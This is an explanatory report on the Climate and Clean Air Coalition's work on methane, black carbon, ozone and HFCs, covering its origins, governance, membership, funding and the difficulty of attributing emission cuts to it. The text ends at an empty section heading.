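# What the Climate and Clean Air Coalition Has Achieved on Short-Lived Climate Pollutants

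## What are short-lived climate pollutants, and why was a coalition formed to cut them?

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition is a voluntary partnership of governments, international agencies and non-governmental organisations. Its members work to cut short-lived climate pollutants, which warm the climate but leave the air fairly quickly. The four pollutants are methane, black carbon (the light-absorbing part of soot), ground-level ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are manufactured gases used mainly for cooling. Six countries and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the coalition on 16 February 2012, and UNEP hosts its secretariat in Paris.

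The main reason to treat these pollutants separately from carbon dioxide is that they leave the air much sooner. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that emissions accumulate over decades, and the warming it causes depends on the total emitted. Warming from a short-lived gas depends on the current rate of emission. Methane lasts about 12 years on average. If the air removes it at a steady rate, about 37% of any release remains after 12 years and about 8% after 30. So if the world halved its methane emissions and held them there, the amount of human-made methane in the air would fall towards half its current level within a few decades, whereas halving carbon dioxide emissions would only slow the growth of the total.

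### The four pollutants

*Reducing Emissions of Short-Lived Climate Pollutants* (Yamineva, Kulovesi and Recio, 2024), a volume of scientific and legal studies, takes its estimates of warming from the latest assessment by the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The estimates use radiative forcing, the amount by which a substance changes the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. A positive number means warming.

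| Pollutant | Main human sources | Time in the air | Forcing, 1750–2019 (watts per square metre) | Warming by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Livestock, rice, fossil fuel production, waste | About 12 years | 0.54 from the gas itself; 1.19 with its knock-on effects | About 0.6°C with knock-on effects |
| Ozone | None directly; it forms from other gases | Hours to weeks | 0.47 | About 0.2°C |
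| Black carbon | Stoves, diesel engines, open burning | Days to weeks | 0.11 (range −0.20 to 0.42) | Under 0.1°C |
| HFCs | Refrigeration, air conditioning, foams | 15 years on average | 0.04 | Very small |

Carbon dioxide's figure on the same scale is 2.16. The rows can't be added together because methane helps form ozone, so methane's higher figure includes part of ozone's warming.

Like any greenhouse gas, methane warms the planet by absorbing heat rising from the surface and sending part of it back down. *Time to Act*, an early brochure from the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, attributed about 60% of methane emissions to human activity. Farming, fossil fuels and waste produced 93% of these human-caused emissions in 2005. Methane harms lungs and crops mainly by helping to form ozone.

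Ozone forms in sunlight from other pollutants, called precursors, rather than being emitted directly. AirClim's *Air quality measures with climate benefits* lists these as methane, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (such as vapours from fuels and solvents). The precursors that react quickly produce city smog. Methane reacts slowly, so it spreads around the globe and raises the background ozone level to which local smog adds. People in a city that cleans up its traffic may therefore still breathe ozone formed partly from methane released on another continent. Ozone in the stratosphere shields life from ultraviolet light, but near the ground it inflames airways, triggers asthma and damages plant tissue, which lowers crop yields and reduces the carbon dioxide that plants absorb. Yamineva and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.4 million premature deaths from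 ozone in 2019. The coalition's brochure had used an older figure of 150,000 a year, which suggests how uncertain these estimates are.

Black carbon is a particle that absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. When it settles on snow or ice, it darkens the surface and speeds melting. Homes, businesses and transport produced about 80% of human-caused black carbon emissions in 2005. It is one of the fine particles that pass from the lungs into the blood. In 2019, fine particles outdoors caused around 4.1 million premature deaths and those from household smoke caused around 2.3 million, though these totals cover all fine particles, not just black carbon. Black carbon can also reduce harvests by dimming sunlight, heating leaves and shifting rainfall.

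The incomplete burning that produces soot also releases organic carbon, and many fuels give off sulphur that turns into sulphate. These particles scatter sunlight back to space. They also act as seeds for cloud droplets. With more seeds, the same water vapour forms more and smaller droplets, which make clouds reflect more light and last longer. Black carbon can seed clouds too, which is one reason its range in the table extends below zero. A filter or a better stove removes the cooling particles together with the warming ones, so the net effect on the climate depends on the source. Diesel exhaust contains a lot of black carbon relative to cooling particles, while smoke from wildfires and burning fields has a more even mix. The health case for cutting soot is therefore much stronger than the climate case, which holds for some sources and is doubtful for others.

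HFCs differ from the other short-lived climate pollutants in that they have no natural source and do no widespread direct harm to health. Some are not short-lived, since individual compounds last from a year to hundreds of years. Their present effect is tiny, but around 2011 people worried about their growth. Emissions of the most potent HFCs were rising by 8% or more a year, and UNEP projected that by 2050 HFCs could equal 7 to 19% of carbon dioxide emissions.

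### What international rules covered in early 2012

Three bodies of international law touched these pollutants when the coalition began, and each left a hole.

The broadest agreement was the UN climate convention of 1992. It covers carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", including methane and HFCs. It does not cover black carbon, because black carbon is not a gas. Binding emission targets came only with the convention's Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and they applied only to developed countries, for the years 2008 to 2012. Governments could meet their targets with any mix of cuts across six gases, so a country could comply without reducing its methane. Ozone was not among the six. The usual method of converting between gases compared their warming over a hundred years, which made methane's strong early warming look modest. Developing countries, the likely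 source of most future growth in methane and HFCs, had no targets, although some hosted methane and HFC projects that rich countries paid for in return for emission credits.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, helped create the HFC problem. As it phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, manufacturers switched to HFCs, which barely affect the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. The treaty did not limit HFCs until its parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

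The main agreement on air pollution, the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, centred on Europe and North America. Its Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, two of the pollutants that form ozone. An earlier protocol on volatile organic compounds had explicitly excluded methane from its targets. The parties added black carbon to the Gothenburg Protocol on 4 May 2012, less than three months after the coalition's launch. They had been negotiating for five years, so the coalition can hardly have caused the change. The amendment took legal effect only in 2019, and 26 parties had joined it by 2022. Asia and Africa, where the coalition expected soot emissions to rise most, were largely outside the convention.

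In February 2012, none of these treaties limited black carbon by name. Methane and HFCs had binding targets only in rich countries, and only as part of a basket of greenhouse gases. Ozone rules were regional and did not cover one of the main pollutants that form it. No forum dealt with all four pollutants together, or with the overlap between air quality and near-term warming that had drawn attention to them.

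### How the label arose

Until the 1990s, few scientists would have put these substances in one category. Black carbon looked like a leftover of the industrial past, at least to Western governments. Methane levels had nearly stopped rising, and HFCs were hardly in use. In the volume by Yamineva and colleagues, Niklas Löther traces how the substances came to be grouped together, using scientific assessments, the coalition's communiqués and seven interviews with people involved.

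The Indian Ocean Experiment, a UNEP-sponsored study of air pollution over South and East Asia, measured the haze from ships, planes and satellites. It showed that rain takes longer to remove soot from the air than researchers had assumed, and that the soot gathers seasonally into "brown clouds" that can cover much of the region. The clouds dim the surface and heat the air above it, and the researchers feared that the haze could divert the monsoon.

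In a 2000 article, the climate scientist James Hansen drew on this and related work to argue that governments should give priority to black carbon, methane and certain other gases, because carbon dioxide emissions would keep rising for decades anyway. George W. Bush alluded to the article during that year's presidential race to counter Al Gore's call for deeper carbon dioxide cuts, and environmentalists and many fellow scientists shunned it. Several developing countries, led by India, denounced the brown-cloud research as a way for the West to shift blame from its own past emissions onto subsistence farmers, and their opposition blocked further UNEP studies for several years.

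A scientific working group of the Arctic Council, the forum of Arctic states, revived the idea. It published two technical reports in 2008 and a summary for policymakers in 2009 on black carbon, methane and other ozone precursors, which it called "short-lived climate forcers". The United States pushed for the work and provided initial funding, although some in the group feared it would distract from carbon dioxide. Perhaps for that reason, the reports stressed that cuts to these pollutants had to come on top of carbon dioxide cuts. They offered no solid numbers and hardly any practical advice.

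In December 2009, the Copenhagen climate summit failed to produce the global agreement that governments had promised. Frustrated officials looked for measures they could take without a treaty, and UNEP, which was still interested in short-lived climate pollutants, returned to the subject.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) produced the *Integrated Assessment of Black Carbon and Tropospheric Ozone* (2011). The assessors selected their measures with GAINS, a computer model of emissions and ways to control them, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *New assessment of black carbon and tropospheric ozone's role in climate change* (2011). The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria that owns the model, counts 16 measures in the final list. The methane measures included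 draining gas from coal seams before mining, plugging leaks in oil and gas production, and upgrading wastewater plants. The black carbon measures included cleaner stoves and brick kilns, particle traps on diesel vehicles, and a ban on burning crop waste in the open.

If every country carried out all 16 by 2030, a demanding condition, methane emissions would be about 40% lower and black carbon emissions about 80% lower than in a reference scenario. The assessors expected this to prevent about 2.4 million premature deaths a year from outdoor air pollution (range 0.7 to 4.6 million) and save over 50 million tonnes of crops (range 30 to 135 million). It would also reduce the warming expected by 2050 by about 0.5°C, though that estimate predates the IPCC's latest downward revision for black carbon.

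Unlike the Arctic reports, the assessment gave governments a list of actions and their expected benefits. UNEP said in its press release that the science was now mature enough to call for "a robust policy response by nations". A follow-up report in November 2011, funded by the Swedish government, examined costs. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), about half of the cuts could come from measures that save money over the lifetime of the investment.

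If a measure pays for itself and people still don't adopt it, something other than its lifetime cost must be stopping them. They may lack the upfront money or not know about the option, or a ministry may lack the staff to write and enforce a rule. Some of the 16 measures, such as getting the dirtiest vehicles off the road, depend more on governance than on equipment. A voluntary coalition could plausibly work on obstacles like these.

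### The launch and its motives

Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, launched the coalition in February 2012. The founding governments were Bangladesh, Canada, Ghana, Mexico, Sweden and the United States, with UNEP as the seventh partner. According to Löther, the United States was the driving force. It turned first to Canada and Mexico, which it already worked with on environmental matters through a North American commission, and the other countries were invited later for geographical balance.

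The founders adopted UNEP's argument almost unchanged, but they added HFCs to the category and changed its name from "forcers" to "pollutants". UNEP had assessed HFCs separately, and earlier IPCC reports had grouped them with carbon dioxide as long-lived gases. The founders included them because talks on HFCs were starting under the Montreal Protocol and the coalition was a way to advance those talks. The new name was narrower, since a climate forcer can also cool, as sulphate does. In the United States air pollution was much less divisive than global warming, and the Obama administration hoped that linking the two would win support from both parties. Poorer members liked the word "pollutants" because they thought rich countries cared too much about the climate and too little about the air people in poorer countries were breathing. Löther's evidence for these motives comes largely from two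 interviews, one with a former delegate of a founding government and one with a member of the coalition's advisory committee, and he says only that the wish to link the two problems "may" explain the new name. That explanation does fit what members did afterwards, when richer countries kept stressing climate and poorer ones health.

The older objections persisted under the new name. The list of 16 included cookstoves and field burning, which are practices of the poor, so the Indian complaint about shifted blame still partly applied. The founders could answer that the people who breathe the smoke gain most from clearing it, which is true of soot but less so of methane or HFCs. They answered the fear of distraction by saying the work would complement cuts in carbon dioxide, not replace them. They were less consistent about the purpose of this work. Part of the idea's appeal after Copenhagen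 had been that slower warming would buy time to get off fossil fuels, but within a few years the coalition wrote in its brochure that cutting these pollutants "does not buy us any time to act on CO2".

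## How does the coalition work, and what does it ask of its members?

The coalition operates under a framework document, not a treaty, and has no legal personality. Governments steer it, and the Trust Fund, a pool of voluntary donations, pays for its staff and projects. No member can oblige another to cut emissions, so many of the coalition's decisions are about how to spend the fund.

### From a ministry's request to a project

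According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Governance* page, the secretariat drafts a work plan and budget each year in consultation with the partners, and the Board endorses the draft before all the partners approve it. The Board makes decisions on behalf of the whole partnership and has the main say over the Trust Fund. The partners elect two co-chairs for staggered two-year terms to preside over meetings. UNEP also hosts the fund but doesn't set the priorities.

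Once the partners have approved the plan, the secretariat manages grants to implementing bodies, such as UN agencies, research institutes and NGOs, which work alongside a government, often at its request. The coalition's *Annual Report 2025* gives the example of the Central African Republic, whose environment ministry asked for help measuring livestock emissions. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began the work with the ministry in 2023. Under the simplest IPCC method, a government multiplies its number of cattle by a standard emission figure. The project moved the country to a method that derives the figure from data on its own animals, so the national emissions accounts can reflect changes in feed or breeding. This gave the ministry better numbers for its national climate pledge and for applications for climate finance, though the project did not itself cut any methane.

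Under the Challenge Programme, which the coalition introduced in 2025, it names a problem and organisations submit competing proposals to solve it. One of the first calls was for ways to spread electric cooking in Africa.

Donors have an extra way to influence these decisions. In 2025 the coalition upgraded its funding task team to a Funding Committee, open to every Board member and every donor. A government that pays into the fund can therefore join funding discussions without a Board seat, while one that only receives grants needs a seat or an invitation. The Board and the partners still have to approve the budget, so donors don't control it. *Climate club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications on small-group climate cooperation, notes that some donors to such groups earmark their money and that researchers know little about how far donors shape the groups' priorities.

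### Scientists, hubs and ministers

Three other parts of the coalition feed into this cycle without controlling the money.

The Scientific Advisory Panel, chaired by the climate scientist Drew Shindell, includes researchers from every region. In 2025 its members helped produce a global report on methane and worked on two larger assessments. The panel enables the coalition to keep producing assessments like UNEP's 2011 assessment. A separate Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on equipment and costs. In 2025 the Board widened that panel's remit to all the pollutants and asked it for recommendations on finance.

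Officials and specialists meet in the sector hubs to compare methods. The hubs cover agriculture, cooling, fossil fuels, household energy, heavy-duty vehicles and waste, and are led by partners (Japan and the Maldives lead the one on cooling). Each hub can set a direction for its field, as the household energy hub did in 2025 when it approved a strategy centred on electric cooking. The coalition counted 39 sector meetings that year and more than 400 active organisations, about twice its number of partners, which suggests that many participants come from outside the membership.

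Ministers meet once a year, often alongside a larger UN gathering, and occasionally adopt a joint statement. These statements range from the Oslo Communiqué of 2013 to a ministerial declaration in 2026. They can bring a subject to the attention of people who control budgets and laws. The 2017 statement, for example, dealt with agriculture and municipal waste. The statements rarely contain numbers that anyone could check later.

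### What joining requires

A government that wants to join endorses the framework document, names the areas it wants to work on and proposes action in them. The coalition then decides whether to admit the government. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Our partners* page, each partner commits to "meaningful action" on the four pollutants, at home and abroad.

The coalition does not define how much action is meaningful. It has no emission target for the group and asks for none from individual members. It charges no fee but expects each partner to contribute money or in-kind support, though it does not penalize partners that contribute nothing.

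All partners make the same vague promise. In return, they can help set the coalition's goals, stand for positions in its governing bodies, share knowledge and look for projects to join. The most tangible benefit, money for projects, is available only to poorer states that qualify for official development assistance, the standard category for foreign aid.

The argument for such light terms is that a government that would refuse a target may still accept help. An official who wants cleaner brick kilns, for example, can ask for advice without first getting the finance ministry to agree to an emission limit. The drawback is that outsiders can infer almost nothing about what a government intends to do from its membership.

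### Who has joined

The coalition grew from 6 founding states in 2012 to 69 state partners by about 2020 and 102 by the end of 2025. Nine states joined in 2025, including Indonesia and South Africa. The coalition also has 111 non-state partners. In interviews with researchers in 2018, two officials or experts said they wanted China, Brazil and Indonesia to join because emissions cuts there would matter so much. Brazil has since joined and become a co-chair, and Indonesia joined later. At COP30, the UN climate conference in November 2025, China hosted a summit on methane and similar gases with the coalition's two co-chairs, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

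It is unclear what share of global emissions of these pollutants the members account for. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, the coalition put the partnership's share at about 70%. Further down, it put the country partners' share at about 60%. The second figure leaves out non-state partners, but NGOs and research institutes can't account for a tenth of the world's emissions. The two figures may come from different years or cover different lists of pollutants, since not everyone counts nitrous oxide as a "super pollutant". The coalition doesn't explain the difference. On its partners page, it uses another measure and says the partnership has 50% of the world's potential for cutting these pollutants.

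The highest figure measures the total emissions of the coalition's member countries, whether or not anyone has promised to reduce them. A treaty with targets covering 60% of emissions would be much stronger than a partnership whose members produce 60%.

### The money

The coalition and the researchers who follow it have published several totals. They overlap and measure different things, so they can't be added up.

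| Period | US dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017 | 80 million | All funding to that point |
| Since 2021 | 100 million | Money raised |
| 2022 to mid-2025 | Over 81 million | Budget |
| 2022 to 2025 | 51 million | Commitments to 196 projects |
| 2025 | 25 million | Budget for the year |
| From 2026 | 43 million a year | Annual budget |

The $51 million for projects works out at about $260,000 per project, or roughly $560,000 over four years for each of the 91 countries that received support. Sums like these can pay for a study, a training course or a consultant to help draft a regulation, but not for rebuilding a landfill or replacing a bus fleet, so any large effect has to come from what governments and investors do afterwards. Other funders in the field are bigger. The Global Methane Hub, a philanthropic fund that also gives to the coalition, raised over $300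 million in 2024, according to Unger.

The increase to $43 million a year, a figure from the coalition's *CCAC Trust Fund* page, is meant to pay for a change of method. At COP30 the British and Brazilian ministers launched the Super Pollutant Country Action Accelerator, a three-year programme for aid-eligible countries. It pays for a dedicated coordination team inside the government and for help with policies, regulations and enforcement. Its designers modelled it on the Montreal Protocol, under which countries have received sustained support and not just one-off projects. The first seven countries are Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

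The coalition wants at least 30 countries in the Accelerator by 2030 and estimates that this will take $150 million, or about $5 million a country. That is roughly nine times what the average country received between 2022 and 2025, though part of the $150 million would come from other development partners. The Indian environment magazine Down To Earth reported from COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, that a further $25 million would double the programme to 14 countries, including Uzbekistan as a new member. Canada, Finland and Switzerland provided new funds. Fourteen countries would be nearly half the target, but the first seven only began work in 2026, too recently to judge the results.

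In September 2026 the coalition also published a *Super Pollutant Prioritisation Strategy* for 2026 to 2030. It comes with a template for an "offer of support", which suggests that carrying out the strategy, like most of the coalition's work, will depend on what partners volunteer.

### Is the United States still in?

The United States co-chaired the Climate and Clean Air Coalition from 2021 to 2025 and nominally remains a partner. The coalition's partner directory still listed it in August 2026.

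In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump told US agencies to leave 66 comparable bodies, including the UN climate convention, the IPCC and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which links the United States with Canada and Mexico. The list omits the coalition and UNEP. The coalition's informality doesn't explain its omission, because the list includes other loose partnerships such as the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact. Trump said he was still reviewing other bodies.

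It is less clear whether the United States is still a donor. The coalition's *United States of America* page records $18.2 million in American contributions to the Trust Fund, but much of the text dates from the Biden years. The coalition's 2025 annual report thanks the United States in a list of donors since 2022, without giving an amount or a date. Neither entry is evidence of a payment since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that his administration has ended funding to help vulnerable countries cope with climate change and sent no delegation to COP31.

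The United States is most likely a partner in name only and a past donor. The coalition's finances seem to have withstood the loss of US support, since its budget rose by about 70% in the year Trump ordered the withdrawals. A place on the list of partners means little. Membership is free and inactivity carries no penalty, so a government that has lost interest has no reason to bother leaving.

### What members said about it

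Most of what outsiders know about how the coalition works internally comes from a 2020 study by Unger and two colleagues. They held 14 interviews, including one preliminary talk, between April and October 2018. They spoke to officials from member countries in Africa, Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, and to people from the secretariat, research institutes, NGOs and intergovernmental organisations. They also read the coalition's reports and strategies.

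Most of the interviewees belonged to member organisations, and the researchers had attended the coalition's working groups and helped write reports. They acknowledged that such material couldn't support an objective evaluation of the coalition's effectiveness. The material is better evidence of what members valued and what annoyed them.

The strength people named most often, in seven of the interviews, was that the coalition had put these pollutants on the political agenda, from city governments up to international summits. Six praised the network of contacts. People could discuss technical problems without defending a negotiating position, and NGOs and scientists took part on almost the same footing as governments, although they had no vote in the steering committee, as the governing body was then called. The researchers concluded that the coalition contributed most by preparing the ground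 for emission cuts. It did this by raising awareness and through what they call orchestration, which means coordinating many organisations by persuasion and support, without the power to command them. The cuts it had made directly were modest, and the researchers found it hard to attribute wider ones to it.

Five interviewees complained that many partners did little or nothing, or were unwilling to commit to significant action, and that activity had fallen over time. The researchers found the same pattern in the participant lists for the coalition's 11 thematic initiatives, which did similar work to today's hubs. Six interviewees thought emission cuts were coming too slowly. Four of the interviewees who complained about inactive partners had also praised the coalition for raising awareness.

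The researchers thought the inactivity might be a sign of free riding, where a member benefits from a group without contributing its share. They also suggested that some partners may have been dissatisfied with what the coalition gave them. Their evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. A small environment ministry might go quiet for either reason, or simply because it was overstretched. The members showed no desire to expel or penalise anyone.

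Agreement also became harder as the coalition grew. Some partners wanted scientific support, and others wanted money for local projects. Some cared mainly about methane or diesel, while others wanted the coalition to campaign for faster action at UN summits. By the time the study appeared, the coalition had 145 partners and had begun to resemble the UN negotiations that some members had once hoped it could be an alternative to. To cope, it gave a small elected committee the final say over most decisions.

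### Is it a club?

Researchers often call groups like this one climate clubs. The idea comes from economics and addresses countries' incentive to wait for others to act. In a hypothetical case, a measure costs one country 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of 100 countries, including the one that pays. The total benefit is 100, but the country that pays gets back only 1, so it loses 9 by acting.

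A club changes that calculation. In the kind that the economist James Buchanan described in 1965, members share a benefit that outsiders can't have. If the benefit is worth more than 9 and only countries that act can enjoy it, a country gains by acting. William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed in 2015 instead to penalise countries that stay out. A tariff that costs an outsider more than 9 has the same effect. Both versions need someone who can decide which countries are members in good standing, and who can withhold the benefit or impose the penalty.

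Measured against that standard, the coalition offers these benefits:

- **Project money** comes closest to an exclusive benefit, since the coalition now reserves it for aid-eligible partners. Yet Unger and her colleagues found that some of the activities it paid for took place in non-member countries, and the governments that fill the fund can't draw on it.
- **Tools and guidance** are mostly for partners, but anyone can download some of them from the website.
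- **Reputation** does attach to members. Some interviewees said the coalition's name helped them defend a method or policy at home. A label that any willing government can have for free is a weak signal, though.
- **Trust and contacts** go to people who turn up, so a partner that never attends gets little of either.
- **Cleaner air** goes to any country that cuts its soot, whether or not it has joined.

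The coalition therefore isn't a club by Buchanan's standard, and it falls well short of Nordhaus's. It does meet the loosest definition in the literature, which requires only a group smaller than the UN climate convention that aims to cooperate on cutting emissions. Unger and her colleagues chose a middle course, requiring only that benefits be additional, meaning that they wouldn't exist without the group and go mainly to its members. The coalition meets that condition, but so would almost any organisation that is useful to its members. It is better described as what the political scientist Jessica Green calls a "pseudo-club", a group with non-binding standards, open entry and no checks on compliance.

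A group without penalties can still plausibly work for soot, because much of the benefit of cutting it stays in the country that makes the cuts. If cleaner air is worth 7 to the country in the example, its loss from acting falls from 9 to 2, and a small grant or some free advice might cover the rest. Such a group has less to offer where the gains spread across the world, as they do with HFCs and much of the methane problem, unless the measure also saves money or a treaty requires it.

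Unger found in her review that no existing climate club imposes tariffs or comparable sanctions, and that most of the literature analyses hypothetical clubs. Existing clubs mostly share knowledge, train officials and support policy. A club that sets a demanding condition may attract mainly those who already meet it. She cites research on the Powering Past Coal Alliance, most of whose members had no coal power when they joined or were already well on the way to phasing it out.

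In *Preparing the playing field*, Unger and Thielges (2021) compared the coalition with two very different groups, the G20 of large economies and the Under2 Coalition, whose members include regional governments. They found that all three contributed in much the same way, by raising awareness, coordinating others and building networks. This may mean that voluntary groups take on these tasks whatever their membership, because they have no power to do more. But the comparison used the same framework as the earlier study and shared an author with it, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

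Some people interviewed in 2018 described an especially active set of partners, and the researchers wondered whether a "club within the club" might form around them. The Accelerator is a smaller group with more money, and countries outside it get none of that support, so it is closer to Buchanan's idea than the coalition as a whole is. But it brings together governments that receive help, whereas the researchers had in mind partners that would drive ambitious action themselves.

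## How can the coalition's effect be told apart from national policy?

When emissions fall in a member country, the coalition may have caused all of the drop, part of it or none. Governments also cut pollution because smog has become a political problem, a treaty requires it, another donor is paying, or cleaner equipment has become cheaper. The coalition's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the coalition. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so anyone who credits the coalition with a result is relying on an estimate of it, even if they don't state one.

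The coalition is harder to assess than a fund that buys equipment, because it spends modest sums on advice and relies on governments to act on it. It also reports two kinds of result together, and its *Annual reports* page labels the 2025 edition "Partners' actions and Coalition-funded results". A partner's action may have happened without the coalition's help, since a government can pass a law with its own staff and money and still appear in the report. Funded results are easier to link to the coalition, at least until the project ends.

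### From a grant to less warming

If a coalition grant helps a government write its first soot limit for trucks, several things still have to happen before the grant affects the climate, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | In the truck example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A grant pays for an engineer and a lawyer | Contracts and accounts |
| Output | They write a draft standard | The draft |
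| Outcome | The government adopts and enforces it, and refineries supply suitable fuel | The published law, fuel samples, inspection records |
| Emissions | Trucks give off less soot | Exhaust tests combined with traffic data |
| Warming | The air absorbs slightly less heat | A climate model, using the emissions estimate |

The money and the draft law are easy to document because the contractor has to account for both. There is usually no evidence of what happened afterward. A grant may last a year or two, but a law can take longer to pass and even longer to change which trucks are on the road. By the time anyone could measure the result, the project team has often moved on.

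Many of the country results in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Annual report 2023* are outputs or early outcomes. Kenya had finished a national action plan, Malawi would soon begin one, and Nigeria was working to put methane guidelines for oil and gas into practice. These steps may lead to lower emissions, but someone would have to check later whether they did.

One country's truck rule changes the global temperature far too little to measure, so analysts calculate the effect from the emissions estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over. Filters that remove soot also remove particles that cool the climate, which further complicates the calculation.

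The coalition has long known about these gaps. IISD's *Summary report, 24–25 February 2015* (2015) describes a meeting at which a task force on demonstrating impact presented seven groups of indicators. Two covered emission reductions and the resulting benefits. The other five covered what comes before emission reductions: awareness, training and institutions, policies, finance, and the spread of good practices and technologies. The task force's chair, Caroline Dickson, said some initiatives might not be able to report on every indicator and that they would also need to report the baselines from which to measure change.

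Reporting matters because a baseline is very hard to reconstruct once an old brick kiln has gone. Some participants wanted the coalition to focus on action instead, which was a reasonable concern because a small ministry that spends weeks filling in forms has less time to inspect kilns.

### Measuring equipment before and after

The most direct method is to measure a piece of equipment, replace it, and measure again:

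*Annual saving = (old emissions per unit − new emissions per unit) × units produced per year*

In a hypothetical case, an old kiln gives off 2 kilograms of soot for every thousand bricks and its replacement gives off 0.5. If the owner makes 4 million bricks a year, the new kiln cuts soot by 1.5 × 4,000 = 6,000 kilograms, or 6 tonnes, a year. To trust that number, an evaluator needs tests of both kilns in normal use, a reliable count of bricks, and a later visit to check that the new kiln is still running and the old one isn't.

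Even measuring emissions can be hard. At the February 2015 meeting, Switzerland's representative said the brick initiative lacked an integrated way to measure kiln emissions, and Kenya reported limited capacity to track air pollution. The coalition's scientists warned that estimates of methane, particularly from oil and gas, could be too low by as much as 150%. If a company replaces a poor estimate with a proper measurement halfway through a project, its reported emissions can jump even though nothing has changed at the plant.

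The formula also assumes that without the project the owner would have kept the old kiln, which is doubtful when the new equipment saves money. If the owner would have switched after four years anyway to save fuel, the project deserves credit for only those four years, not the whole life of the new kiln. An evaluator can look for clues in what owners of similar kilns did without a grant.

Before-and-after comparisons work much less well for whole countries, because so much else changes. *Evaluation of the Core Climate Change Mitigation Program* (2022), Environment and Climate Change Canada's review of its own climate regulations, found this problem. Emissions from road transport had risen despite stricter vehicle standards, because the sector had grown, people drove further and many chose larger vehicles. Emissions from coal power had fallen, but mainly because Ontario had closed its coal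 plants. A before-and-after comparison would have made the vehicle standards look harmful and credited federal rules with the effect of a provincial decision.

The evaluators could not yet see the effect of the programme's newer measures in the emissions trends, even though Canada had written those measures itself and had several years of national emissions data. An outside body that had paid only for advice on such a measure would find its share of the effect even harder to detect.

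The coalition's account of its influence on public debate has the same weakness. It says these pollutants were "largely overlooked" in 2012 and describes how seriously countries take them now. The change is real, but UNEP's 2011 assessment and the Arctic Council's reports had already drawn attention to the subject, and governments' interest might have kept growing without the coalition.

### Counting the years gained

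A project that helps to pass a law needs a different calculation, because many laws would have passed eventually without the coalition. If the coalition brought a law forward, it can take credit for the years gained.

In an invented example, a country adopts a diesel standard that saves 10,000 tonnes of soot a year, and the coalition paid for the drafting. Over 15 years, the standard saves 15 × 10,000 = 150,000 tonnes. If the ministry would have adopted the same standard three years later anyway, the later standard would have saved 12 × 10,000 = 120,000 tonnes over the same 15 years. The coalition can then claim at most the difference of 30,000 tonnes.

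The limit of 30,000 tonnes holds only if the later law would have been just as strict. If the ministry working alone would have written a weaker standard that saved only 8,000 tonnes a year, the later law would have saved 96,000 tonnes in total, and the difference would rise to 54,000. A funder that makes this argument needs to show which clauses its experts strengthened.

The three-year delay is also a guess, though evidence can improve it. The ministry may have published a timetable before the project began, a regional agreement may have set a deadline, or neighbouring countries may have passed similar laws without help. Where the evidence leaves several possibilities open, an evaluator can weight them. Suppose there was a 60% chance of a three-year delay, a 30% chance of no delay, and a 10% chance that the country would never have adopted the standard within the 15 years:

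*0.6 × 30,000 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 150,000 = 33,000 tonnes*

Nearly half of that total comes from the 10% chance that the law would never have passed. If a more generous evaluator raised that chance to 20% and cut the chance of no delay to 20%, the total would rise to 48,000. Nobody can test those probabilities directly, so a funder should publish them alongside the result.

When a soot law takes effect three years earlier, the extra climate benefit largely ends after those three years, because soot leaves the air within weeks. The health benefit lasts longer, since people who avoided a fatal illness during that time live longer. For methane, the extra climate benefit fades over a few decades.

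### When several donors count the same tonnes

Suppose the diesel standard had three funders: the coalition spent $200,000 on drafting, a development bank spent $500,000 on a fuel-testing laboratory, and a foreign aid agency spent $300,000 on training inspectors. If each reports the full cut of 150,000 tonnes, the reported total is 450,000 tonnes, three times the actual cut. The government will also count the cut in its own emissions accounts.

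Counting only the years gained doesn't remove the problem. If the country needed all three kinds of help, the law would have come three years later without any one of them. Each funder can truthfully claim 30,000 tonnes, but the three claims add up to 90,000. The effect can also be undercounted. If two donors were each ready to pay for the same draft, each would have an effect of zero because the other would have stepped in, even if the law would have been late without both.

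One way to make the numbers add up is to divide the 30,000 tonnes in proportion to spending. The coalition paid a fifth of the cost, so it would report 6,000 tonnes.

| How the coalition counts | Tonnes of soot |
|---|---|
| The whole life of the standard | 150,000 |
| Only the three years gained | 30,000 |
| Its share of those years, by spending | 6,000 |

The final figure follows an accounting rule that divides credit by funding. This avoids double counting but assumes that every dollar had the same influence. A cheap legal draft may have mattered more than an expensive laboratory, so the figure can't show who caused the law.

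The coalition works in areas where others are also active. IISD's *Summary report, 8–9 September 2015* (2015) records a proposal for an alliance with the Global Methane Initiative, another voluntary partnership. The US representative, Pamela Franklin, credited that initiative with cuts equivalent to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The two bodies could not have counted the same methane in coal mines and wastewater, where the initiative worked but the coalition did not. Where both supported the same project, adding their totals would count its methane cuts twice.

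Even in Mexico, a founding member, it can be hard to separate the coalition's effect from those of other donors and national policy. From September 2012 to July 2016, UNEP, which also hosted the coalition, ran a separate project there with the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. The project assessed short-lived climate pollutants and developed policies to cut them. Mexico also had its own climate law and strategy covering these pollutants. If Mexican policy improved during those years, the coalition would be only one of at least three possible causes.

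### Tracing how a decision came about

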